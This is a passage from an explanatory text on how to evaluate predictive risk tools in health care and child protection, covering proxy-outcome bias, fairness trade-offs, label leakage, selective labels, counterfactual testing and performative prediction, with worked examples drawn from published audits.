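Researchers have had such a second measure in health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

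The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The researchers obtained scores, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black patients with White patients who had the same score.

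| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm's scores were well calibrated to cost for both groups, but not to health. At the same score, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients, and their high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe. This happened because the health system spent on average $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the data had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes of the spending gap, including transport, work and child care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

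A buyer who checked how well the algorithm predicted cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) makes this point about validity tests in general, arguing that a conventional test would have revealed no problem because cost is easy to measure and the algorithm predicted it well.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect on patients by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at that cutoff. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is probably larger than a real tool could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

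The other estimate is based on something closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data with the same method, changing only the outcome to be predicted. Avoidable costs here are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
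|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but the patients the third model selected accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might reasonably choose differently from one that wants to reach the sickest patients, so the statement of intended use has to specify which of these goals the program serves.

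The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less. At the hospital, 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the program were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

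Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show, and the true gap may be larger. Still, a hospital can often compare several outcomes with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for finding the least biased of several candidate outcomes, and reports that it worked on this problem with only 1,024 patients.

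In child protection, using a child's removal as the outcome may overstate the danger in families whom the authorities watch closely, who then face an investigation. Cost, by contrast, understates the need of people who received too little care, so they miss out on help. Both tools are trained on records of what an institution did, and a test that uses the same records will measure accuracy against those actions rather than against actual danger or need.

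### Objections that a perfect predictor would leave standing

Chouldechova and colleagues propose the "oracle test", a thought experiment for sorting objections to a model. The test is to consider which objections would still stand if an oracle knew with certainty whether each person would have the outcome.

The oracle makes no errors, so it would eliminate complaints about overfitting, false alarms and poor calibration, but the main objection to the health-care algorithm would remain. An oracle that knew every patient's costs for next year would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient on whom the health system will spend more.

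A screening decision may properly depend on more than the risk of removal. A family may need food or medical help even if nobody will ever take the child away. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the Allegheny models may be inadequate for deciding which services a family should get. The oracle also gives no reasons, so it cannot help a parent who asks why an investigator came. Even a simple model can only list the records that raised the score, and those records may have nothing to do with the cause of the danger.

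Even a perfect prediction does not show what would help. It could show that a child will be in foster care within two years without showing whether a visit, a nursery place or drug treatment for a parent would prevent it. Similarly, health systems with care-management programs assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the extra help, but predicting need does not test that assumption.

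More data or a better algorithm cannot resolve an objection that still holds under the oracle test. The organisation has to change the outcome the tool predicts, limit the tool's use or do without it. For other objections, the quality of the actual model matters, and so does the way the evaluator measures that quality.

### What an average and an AUC conceal

The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an organisation with a default action uses only one or two. Chouldechova and colleagues used their replica of the first Allegheny tool to plot sensitivity against false positive rate for each racial group. The curves, and therefore the AUCs, were similar for all groups except children of unknown race. They then marked the point on each curve that corresponds to flagging the 25% of cases with the highest scores. These points were far apart, and the false positive rate was markedly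 higher for mixed-race children than for the others. The AUCs alone would not have shown this.

The researchers also checked calibration by group, meaning how often children with each score were later removed from home, and found a different problem. Among investigated reports with the top score of 20, about 50% of Black children were removed, compared with 30% of White children. A White child with a score of 20 had roughly the same chance of removal as a Black child with a score of 18.

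The replica therefore overestimated the risk for White children relative to Black children at the top of the scale. This error has little effect on a default that applies to every score from 18 up, because White and Black children with those scores would all meet the threshold. It matters more if staff treat a 20 as more urgent than an 18, or if the county raises the threshold to save investigators' time.

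The researchers considered correcting the scores separately for each group, which would raise Black children's top scores relative to White children's. Whether that would be an improvement depends on why the removal rates differ. If Black children with a score of 20 are in more danger than White children with the same score, the correction makes the score more accurate. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children more readily, the correction builds that difference in treatment into the tool. Calibration cannot distinguish the two explanations because it uses removal as the measure of danger.

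### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

An evaluator might want flagged cases to have the same probability of the outcome in every group, and might also want sensitivity and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. If the outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet all three conditions.

The simplest case is a tool that only flags people or leaves them unflagged. With *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of a group who have the outcome, the previous section's formula for the share of flags that are correct, *v*, becomes

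*v* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Solving for the false positive rate gives

*f* = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *s* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows by how much.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 120 | 60 |
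| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

Among people who will not have the outcome, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. To equalise the false positive rates, the agency would have to miss more people in group A, wrongly flag more people in group B, or find a better model. The conflict disappears only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or every flag is correct, as with the oracle. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

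This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was considerably higher for Black defendants than for White ones. The tool's defenders pointed to similar AUCs for the two groups, but the same scores can produce both results.

The choice between these standards depends on the action that follows a flag. If a flag brings a burden, people who will not have the outcome have a strong interest in equal false positive rates. If staff use the score as an estimate of risk, the same score should correspond to the same risk for everyone. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in child protection, an investigation that does not lead to removal counts as a false positive but may still have been justified.

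### Choices in the Allegheny tool that barely change the AUC

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited a later Allegheny model, which they call version 2.1. The county gave them the model's weights, records of reports from 2010 to 2014 and three months of data from 2021, when the model was in service. They asked what would have happened if the developers had made different choices.

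One choice was to score each child but show the screener a single result for the household. Suppose a report names three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the allegation concerns the youngest. The county's rules label the whole household "high risk" because of the oldest child's score. Under these rules, 33% of Black households in the data would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. The number of children did not account for the gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

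The developers had mostly tested the tool one child at a time. When the auditors tested it by household, which is closer to how it is actually used, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps. The unit matters because a family with several children has several chances of a high score. Each child has about a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score. Siblings' scores tend to be alike, so the real figure is lower, but the rate for children still understates the rate for families.

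Another choice was whether to include juvenile probation records. When the auditors retrained the model without them, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with such a record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. About 27% of Black households had at least one member with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households.

The AUC also fell to 0.737 when the auditors removed variables that record whether someone had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. Families cannot change these variables. Removing the behavioural-health records made a similarly small difference to the AUC. Yet the auditors found that, among people with otherwise identical records, those whose alleged perpetrator had a behavioural-health history scored up to three points higher. Only people who use public services appear in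 those records, so a parent who pays for private treatment avoids the extra points.

The retraining shows that AUC gives the county almost no reason to prefer one set of variables over another, even though the choice affects which families receive a high score. The removed variables may still contain information, because related variables can take over their role when the model is retrained. They do not explain most of the racial gap. Among reports with at least five people's records, the model would have recommended an investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the variables for past contact with public systems reduced that gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* says that the analysis showed the tool could be discriminating against parents with disabilities. That statement fairly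 describes a risk but does not measure how many families the extra points affected.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The county had already told reporters that it used the disability-related variables because they help predict removal, and that it knew of no concerns about them from past evaluations or community feedback (Fortune, 2023). ABC 17 News reported that a county spokesman later did not answer detailed questions about criticism of the data, including the ACLU's.

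The county's main argument comes from an older document, in which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) agreed with two ethicists who had reviewed the tool that, because it was more accurate than existing decisions, not using the most accurate measure of risk would raise ethical problems. This may be a good argument for having a tool, but it is a much weaker defence of particular variables when a model without them is almost exactly as accurate.

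### Predictions that come after the doctor has acted

A hospital patient's score changes during the stay, so an evaluator has to decide which scores count. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this decision matters for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

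For each patient with sepsis, the researchers found when the patient first met the formal criteria and when antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test was first ordered. Any of these orders can mean that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The researchers then took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, and repeated the test with earlier cut-off times. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

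| Scores that counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The second is close to the AUC of 0.63 in the earlier Michigan validation. It is a weaker test of early warning than it appears, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. In the third row, 5% of alerts were correct. A hospital picking patients at random would have done about as well, because about the same share of all stays involved sepsis.

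Part of the explanation is label leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome being predicted. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can raise the score. An alert triggered this way reflects what the doctor already suspected. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that they suspect some of the model's data unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicion.

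Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUC, because earlier cut-offs also leave the model with less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so perhaps more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the harder task of predicting earlier.

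The method may also have made both models look worse than they are. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of those without it stayed for more than 86 hours. A longer stay gives more chances for a high score, so comparing each patient's highest score probably biases the result towards higher scores for patients without sepsis. That could help to explain an AUC below 0.5. The false alarms would still occur in practice, because a ward receives an alert whenever the score crosses the threshold.

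The study covers one hospital. In almost half of the sepsis stays, the first of the four orders was for a lactate test, which does not prove that a doctor had recognised sepsis. Even so, the result is strong evidence that version 1 gave Michigan's doctors little warning they did not already have. Version 2 also uses medication as an input, so hospitals testing it need to apply the same cut-offs.

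### A Danish tool with problems in all three choices

In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited Decision Support, a Danish child-protection tool inspired by Allegheny's. Its developers built it using about 120,000 notifications of concern about children, made in 2014 and 2015. Between November 2018 and February 2019, they tried it on 208 cases in two municipalities, showing social workers a score from 1 to 10.

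The tool counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days of a notification, the child was placed outside the home, was the subject of a new severe notification or started receiving a preventive measure. Preventive measures under Danish law range from foster care to practical help, daycare and a place in a youth club. A tool that predicted these events perfectly would be predicting what the authorities did, which for some measures was to give a family ordinary support.

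The auditors found that information from the test data had leaked into training. The developers had standardised the variables, subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread, before they set aside the test data, so the test records influenced the averages used in training. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which similar errors inflated the AUC by up to 0.35. This error alone probably made little difference, however, because with so many records the averages would hardly change without the test data. The developers also split the notifications at random, which is a greater danger. Several notifications can concern the same child, so the developers may have repeated the mistake that inflated the first Allegheny result.

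The inputs and the outcome also overlapped. Reports of a crime by the child, of physical or sexual abuse, or of a parent's substance abuse were inputs, and a further report of the same kind counted as the outcome. Predicting a repeat report from an earlier one is legitimate if the report under assessment does not count as the outcome. But it raises a model's score for finding families whom people already report often, and the model can miss a child whom nobody has reported before.

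The most striking finding was how much age raises the score. The tool is a weighted sum of nine variables, and one recent report of physical or sexual abuse raises the underlying score about as much as being 17 years older. With every variable except age set to zero, a newborn scores 1 and a 17-year-old scores 8. A newborn with one report of a parent's substance abuse scores 6, while a 12-year-old with a single, less serious report, such as one about missing school, scores 7.

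In the trial, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect received a score of 1. The social worker had rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating. The formula gives a 1 at that age only if all the other variables are zero, so the report of neglect had added nothing to the score. A 17-year-old with the same report would have scored 8.

Hansen and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of outcome. Danish authorities receive more notifications about older children and place more of them outside the home. Small children may be unable to tell anyone about abuse, so fewer reports do not mean less danger. A model that learns from the authorities' actions will rate teenagers as being at higher risk even if its developers make no technical mistakes.

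The auditors could calculate scores for invented children, but without the training data they could not measure how often the tool was wrong. They found no evaluation of the version in the trial, only an AUC of 0.75 for an earlier one. The documents did not specify which preventive measures counted as maltreatment. They also did not describe how the developers had prepared the data, which the auditors learned by email. The developers declined requests to see the code and the evaluation results.

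The formula offers a clue to one of these gaps. Because the developers standardised the variables, the constant term of 0.1175 should be close to the average outcome, which means that about 12% of notifications led to one of the three events. In 2015, Danish authorities received notifications about 56,541 children, and 38,391 children had preventive measures in place. If the developers had counted every measure, the share would probably have been much higher than 12%, so they may have counted only some. Developers should state how they define maltreatment so that outsiders do not have to infer it.

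The developers have since built a new version with a reported AUC of 0.84. They say it is unbiased with respect to sex and ethnicity, but Hansen and colleagues found no published evidence for this. Further trials are on hold because legal experts doubted whether it was lawful to test the tool on real cases.

### A procedure for making the three choices

An organisation can make these choices in the following order, before it sees any test results.

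1. **Describe what the decision-maker needs to know, then name the recorded event that will stand in for it.** *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks of hospital models whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It helps to list everyone whose decision can cause the event or keep it out of the records.
2. **Apply the oracle test.** If a serious objection would remain with perfect predictions, change the outcome or the planned use before spending money on a model.
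3. **Look for a second measure of the same need.** Compare it across groups at equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. If no such measure exists, state that the test cannot show whether the outcome is distorted.
4. **Test the output in the form that staff will see.** If they see one label for each household, count households. At the planned threshold, report sensitivity, the false positive rate and the share of correct flags for each group, along with calibration and the number of people behind each figure.
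5. **Decide which differences between groups would be unacceptable.** The reason should come from what a flag does to a person, since the tool will usually be unable to meet every standard at once.
6. **Find the last moment at which a score could change the decision.** Exclude later scores, and exclude any input that was not yet on record at that moment. If the moment is uncertain, report results for several cut-offs, as in the Michigan study.
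7. **Keep the definitions, the code and the results where an outside evaluator can examine them.** Without these, an evaluator may be able to show that a tool gives strange scores but not how often it is wrong.

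## Testing when decisions hide or change the outcomes

Even when an outcome is well chosen, people's decisions can hide it from the records or change it. If a county closes a report about a child without investigating, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to the child's removal from home. If a hospital's timely treatment prevents a patient's death, the record shows a recovery. Once a tool is in service, it influences such decisions and so changes the data available for testing it later.

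### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Researchers speak of selective labels when outcomes are available only for people who received a particular earlier decision. For example, the hotline screens all reports with the Allegheny tool to decide which to investigate, but Chouldechova and colleagues could test the tool only on the roughly 60% of records that came from investigated reports.

In an invented example, a county receives 1,000 reports, each about one child, and its screeners investigate 400 of them without using a tool. A researcher later runs a tool on the old records.

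| | All reports | Investigated | Removed from home after investigation | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 200 | 60 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 200 | 20 | 550 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 600 |

Among the investigated children, the tool flagged 60 of the 80 whom the county removed, so its sensitivity looks like 75%. To find the sensitivity for all 1,000, the researcher would need to know how many of the other 600 children the county would have removed if it had investigated them.

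Suppose the rates among the uninvestigated children were the same as among the investigated ones, 30% for flagged and 10% for unflagged. That adds 15 flagged children and 55 unflagged ones. The tool then catches 75 of 150, so its true sensitivity is 50%. The test overstated sensitivity because the screeners had investigated most of the flagged reports but few of the others, so most of the tool's misses were in reports that nobody investigated.

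Suppose instead that the screeners were good at recognising safe families, and only 2% of the 550 unflagged children would have been at risk of removal. That adds 11 children instead of 55, and the tool catches 75 of 106, or about 71%. The county's records are identical in both situations, so nobody can tell them apart by analysing the 400 investigated reports.

The same gap in the records that makes the tool look too good on one measure makes its false positive rate look too high. The rate is 140 of 320, or 44%, among investigated children, but about 20% among all 1,000 in either situation.

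The most cautious response is to calculate bounds. If the county would have removed none of the 50 flagged children and all 550 unflagged ones, sensitivity would be about 10%. In the opposite case it would be 85%. That range is too wide to use, but a modest assumption narrows it. If the children whom screeners did not send for investigation were at no greater risk than investigated children with the same flag, sensitivity lies between 44% and 79%. On that basis, a county could go ahead if it requires at least 40%, but not if it requires 60%. The assumption fails if screeners regularly underestimate the risk in some kinds of family, which is one of the faults a county might want a tool to correct.

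Some developers leave out everyone without an outcome. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a model that predicts whether a child in care can successfully return to the family. Its developers kept only the children who had gone home, which the paper presents as a way to avoid bias from selective labels. This does make the outcome clear, because the model predicts what happens if a child goes home. But caseworkers presumably sent home the children they considered safest, and good results for those children may not hold for children still awaiting a decision.

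Medical researchers do the same. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 58 studies of prediction models for patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it.

### Outcomes that treatment changed

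Complete records can mislead too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested machine learning as a way to decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system, which produced readable rules from the same kind of data, had learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

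Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. A hospital that relied on a prediction of low risk to send them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

An ordinary test cannot expose this mistake, because the asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care and the rule therefore made the predictions more accurate. The researchers found the mistake only because they could read the rule. They knew several ways to repair the neural networks for asthma, but decided against using the networks because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

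Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients, 11% of whom had died. It reached an AUC of 0.857, but asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients in the latter two groups also received earlier or more intensive care. A developer can delete the asthma term from such a model or set a higher value by hand. But deleting it only gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as a similar patient without it, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia treated at home more dangerous. If nearly every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the data contain very little information about the right value.

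van Geloven and colleagues call a number like this a risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors go on treating people as they did when the data were collected. They give the example of QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins to prevent heart disease. Its developers ignored statins that patients began during the follow-up period. A low score may therefore mean that similar patients started treatment later, and not that the patient would be safe without it.

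Adding the treatment to the model as an input does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a model from New Zealand, includes whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it predicts a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but that does not mean she should stop taking the drug. People who take it often have a condition that led to the prescription, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, and the model has no separate input for that condition.

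### Testing against the outcome of a stated action

The solution is to define the outcome under a stated action. Let *Y*ᵃ be the outcome a person would have if the organisation took action *a*. For the Allegheny tool, *a* is an investigation and the outcome is removal from home. For the pneumonia models, *a* should have been treatment at home. The records contain *Y*ᵃ only for people who received *a*.

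Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, redefined the usual measures in this way. Let *D* be the action a person received, and let *r*(*x*) be the rate of the outcome among people with records *x* who received action *a*:

*r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *D* = *a*).

Sensitivity under action *a* is then

(sum of *r*(*x*) over everyone flagged) / (sum of *r*(*x*) over everyone scored).

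If all we know about each child in the invented county is whether the tool flagged the report, *r* is 30% for flagged children and 10% for the rest. The formula gives (250 × 0.30) / (250 × 0.30 + 750 × 0.10) = 75/150, or 50%.

That answer is right only under certain assumptions:

- **Consistency.** For someone who received action *a*, the recorded outcome is *Y*ᵃ, and action taken towards one family does not affect another family's outcome. Coston and colleagues assigned all children in a family the same decision for this reason.
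- **Exchangeability.** Among people with the same records, those who received action *a* have the same risk under it as those who did not. In symbols, *Y*ᵃ is independent of *D* given *X*. No test on the data can confirm this.
- **Positivity.** Everyone has some chance of receiving action *a*, so P(*D* = *a* | *X* = *x*) is above zero. Asthma patients who always go to intensive care violate this assumption.

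In the version of the example where the true sensitivity was 71%, exchangeability fails because the screeners had noticed something about the safe families that the flag did not capture. An evaluator can reduce this risk by including in *x* whatever influenced the decision, even if the tool does not use it. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the variables in *x* separately from the tool's inputs. This matters in Allegheny, where the tool does not use the allegation but screeners rely on it heavily.

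To estimate the result from real data, Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" method. It needs a model of the outcome, *r̂*(*x*), and a model of each person's chance of receiving the action, *q̂*(*x*). Each person then counts as

*r̂*(*x*) + (*I* / *q̂*(*x*)) × (*Y* − *r̂*(*x*)),

where *I* is 1 for those who received action *a* and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives unflagged children in the example a 5% risk. It predicts 37.5 removals among all 750. Among the 200 whom the county investigated, it predicts 10, but there were 20. Each of those 200 children stands for 3.75 unflagged children, so the missing 10 removals become 37.5, and the corrected total is 75. If the outcome model is right and the model that supplies the weights is wrong, the errors among the 200 children cancel out, so the faulty weights don't bias the total. The method therefore works when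 only one of the models is wrong, but it doesn't correct for screeners acting on information that nobody recorded.

### Results from the Allegheny hotline

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. This time the action was to screen a report out, and the outcome was another report within six months. They compared an ordinary model, trained on all calls, with a counterfactual model, trained only on calls that the county had screened out.

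Which model looked better depended on the test. The ordinary model did better when both were measured against the recorded outcomes of all calls, and the two were about equal on screened-out calls alone. The doubly robust test estimates what would have happened to every family without an investigation. In that test, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the ordinary model underestimated their risk. Some of the families it rated as safe had probably avoided a new report because the county had intervened.

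Nobody knows the true answer for real families, so the researchers simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew the outcome under each action. The doubly robust test came closest to the truth, and the ordinary test again ranked the worse model higher. However, the simulation was designed to satisfy all the assumptions.

They also compared the models' scores with what social workers later did. If the models had screened in half of all calls, as the county did at the time, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly 50% of the children whom the county later placed outside the home. The counterfactual model would have screened in 73% of them. As predictors of placement, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62.

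This is good evidence against the ordinary model but weaker evidence for the counterfactual one. An AUC of 0.62 is modest, even for a model not built to predict placement. The comparison also assumes that social workers judge risk competently. The doubly robust test relies on outcome estimates from the same screened-out calls that trained the counterfactual model, so unrecorded reasons for screening out a call could distort the model and the test in the same way. As the county found, a new report is also a weak sign of danger.

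The correction also affects comparisons between groups. The counterfactual model appeared poorly calibrated by race under the ordinary test, but not under the doubly robust test. The researchers attribute this to Black families being more likely to be investigated, which lowered their recorded rate of new reports. They illustrate the effect with a school where only boys can get tutoring and everyone tutored passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will appear to raise false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. Adjusting the model to remove this apparent difference between boys and girls would make it less accurate about who needs help.

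### Other ways to fill the gap

An agency can follow people it first turned away. Allegheny received new reports about many of the children it had screened out, and investigated some of them. Chouldechova and colleagues say that in preliminary analyses their models still performed well on children who came back soon and were then screened in. This result doesn't show how well the models perform on children who never came back. That group includes both children who were safe and children whose danger nobody noticed, and screeners most need to know about the children in danger. Even for children who did come back, the family's situation may have changed by the time of the investigation.

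Differences between decision-makers can reveal outcomes that would otherwise have to be guessed. Suppose reports are assigned at random to two screeners, 1,000 to each. The first investigates 400, leading to 80 removals, and the second investigates 600, leading to 95. If the second investigates every report the first would have and 200 more, those 200 account for the 15 additional removals, a rate of 7.5%. This estimates the risk among reports that the first screener would close but the second would investigate.

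Researchers have used such differences to study judges' bail decisions, where it may be reasonable to assume that cases are assigned at random and that judges decide independently. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the approach does not carry over directly to Allegheny, because call screeners and supervisors work in the same place and their decisions depend much more on one another. Even where the method works, it provides no information about reports that every screener would close.

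For such reports, positivity fails, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that ordinary methods then need strong assumptions to extrapolate. The earlier *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) tried another approach on Allegheny's data. Where experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, the method fills in the missing outcome from that decision. This is sensible if the experts agree because the answer is obvious, but if they all make the same mistake, the method records that mistake as the true outcome.

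Outcomes recorded outside the agency avoid part of this difficulty, because they exist whether or not anyone investigated. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the Allegheny tool's developers, compared the tool's scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need emergency or inpatient treatment for an injury (reported in Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*). This supports using removal as a stand-in for harm, but neglect often causes no injury that a hospital would treat, and an investigation can still change whether a child is injured.

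### When the outcome can never be known

The problem is hardest for patients who remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, aged 62, whose doctors expect him to survive with severe brain damage at best. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies, so nobody will find out if the prognosis was wrong. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, such withdrawals are the most common cause of death among these patients.

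Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients at one American centre. For 1,429 of them (57%), the records could not show whether they would have recovered, because doctors had limited treatment or another problem, such as the failure of several organs, had intervened. If developers count all these patients as poor outcomes, their model mostly learns to predict when doctors limit treatment. If developers exclude them, they are left with an atypical group, of whom 68% recovered.

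Shen and colleagues therefore added a third source of information: experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. The estimates came from a study by Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, in which at least three experts judged each of the 1,429 cases from a written summary. Shen and colleagues trained models that gave these estimates different amounts of weight. In the table, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

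| Weight on expert estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The three models have nearly the same AUC, but families would get very different advice based on them. For patients whose treatment had ended, the model without expert estimates makes far more optimistic predictions than the experts. The model that follows the expert estimates closely makes such pessimistic predictions for all patients that it does worse on the known outcomes than giving every patient the average chance of 68%, which would score about 0.22.

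Shen and colleagues are right not to treat the experts' estimates as the truth, because experts who trained in the same tradition as the treating doctors may share their pessimism. Better evidence could come from places where doctors, for legal, cultural or religious reasons, do not withdraw life support, so a pessimistic prognosis cannot cause a death in that way. But the patients and the rest of their care may also differ in those places.

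### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

A tool in service adds a further complication, which researchers call performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it can change the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears after an organisation puts a model with parameters *θ* into service. An ordinary test assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use. (This *D* is a whole distribution of cases, not the action in the formulas above.)

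Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome or help bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two hospital examples. A warning that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge can prompt extra help that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies.

Suppose a tool flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. The tool's sensitivity is therefore 67%, and 40% of its flags are correct. After launch, nurses respond to every flag and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The records now show 10 deteriorations among flagged patients and 20 among the others. Sensitivity appears to have fallen to 33%, and the share of correct flags to 10%. The hospital has helped 30 patients, but anyone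 who looks only at the accuracy figures will think the tool is failing. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the new version will rate similar patients as low-risk, just as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients.

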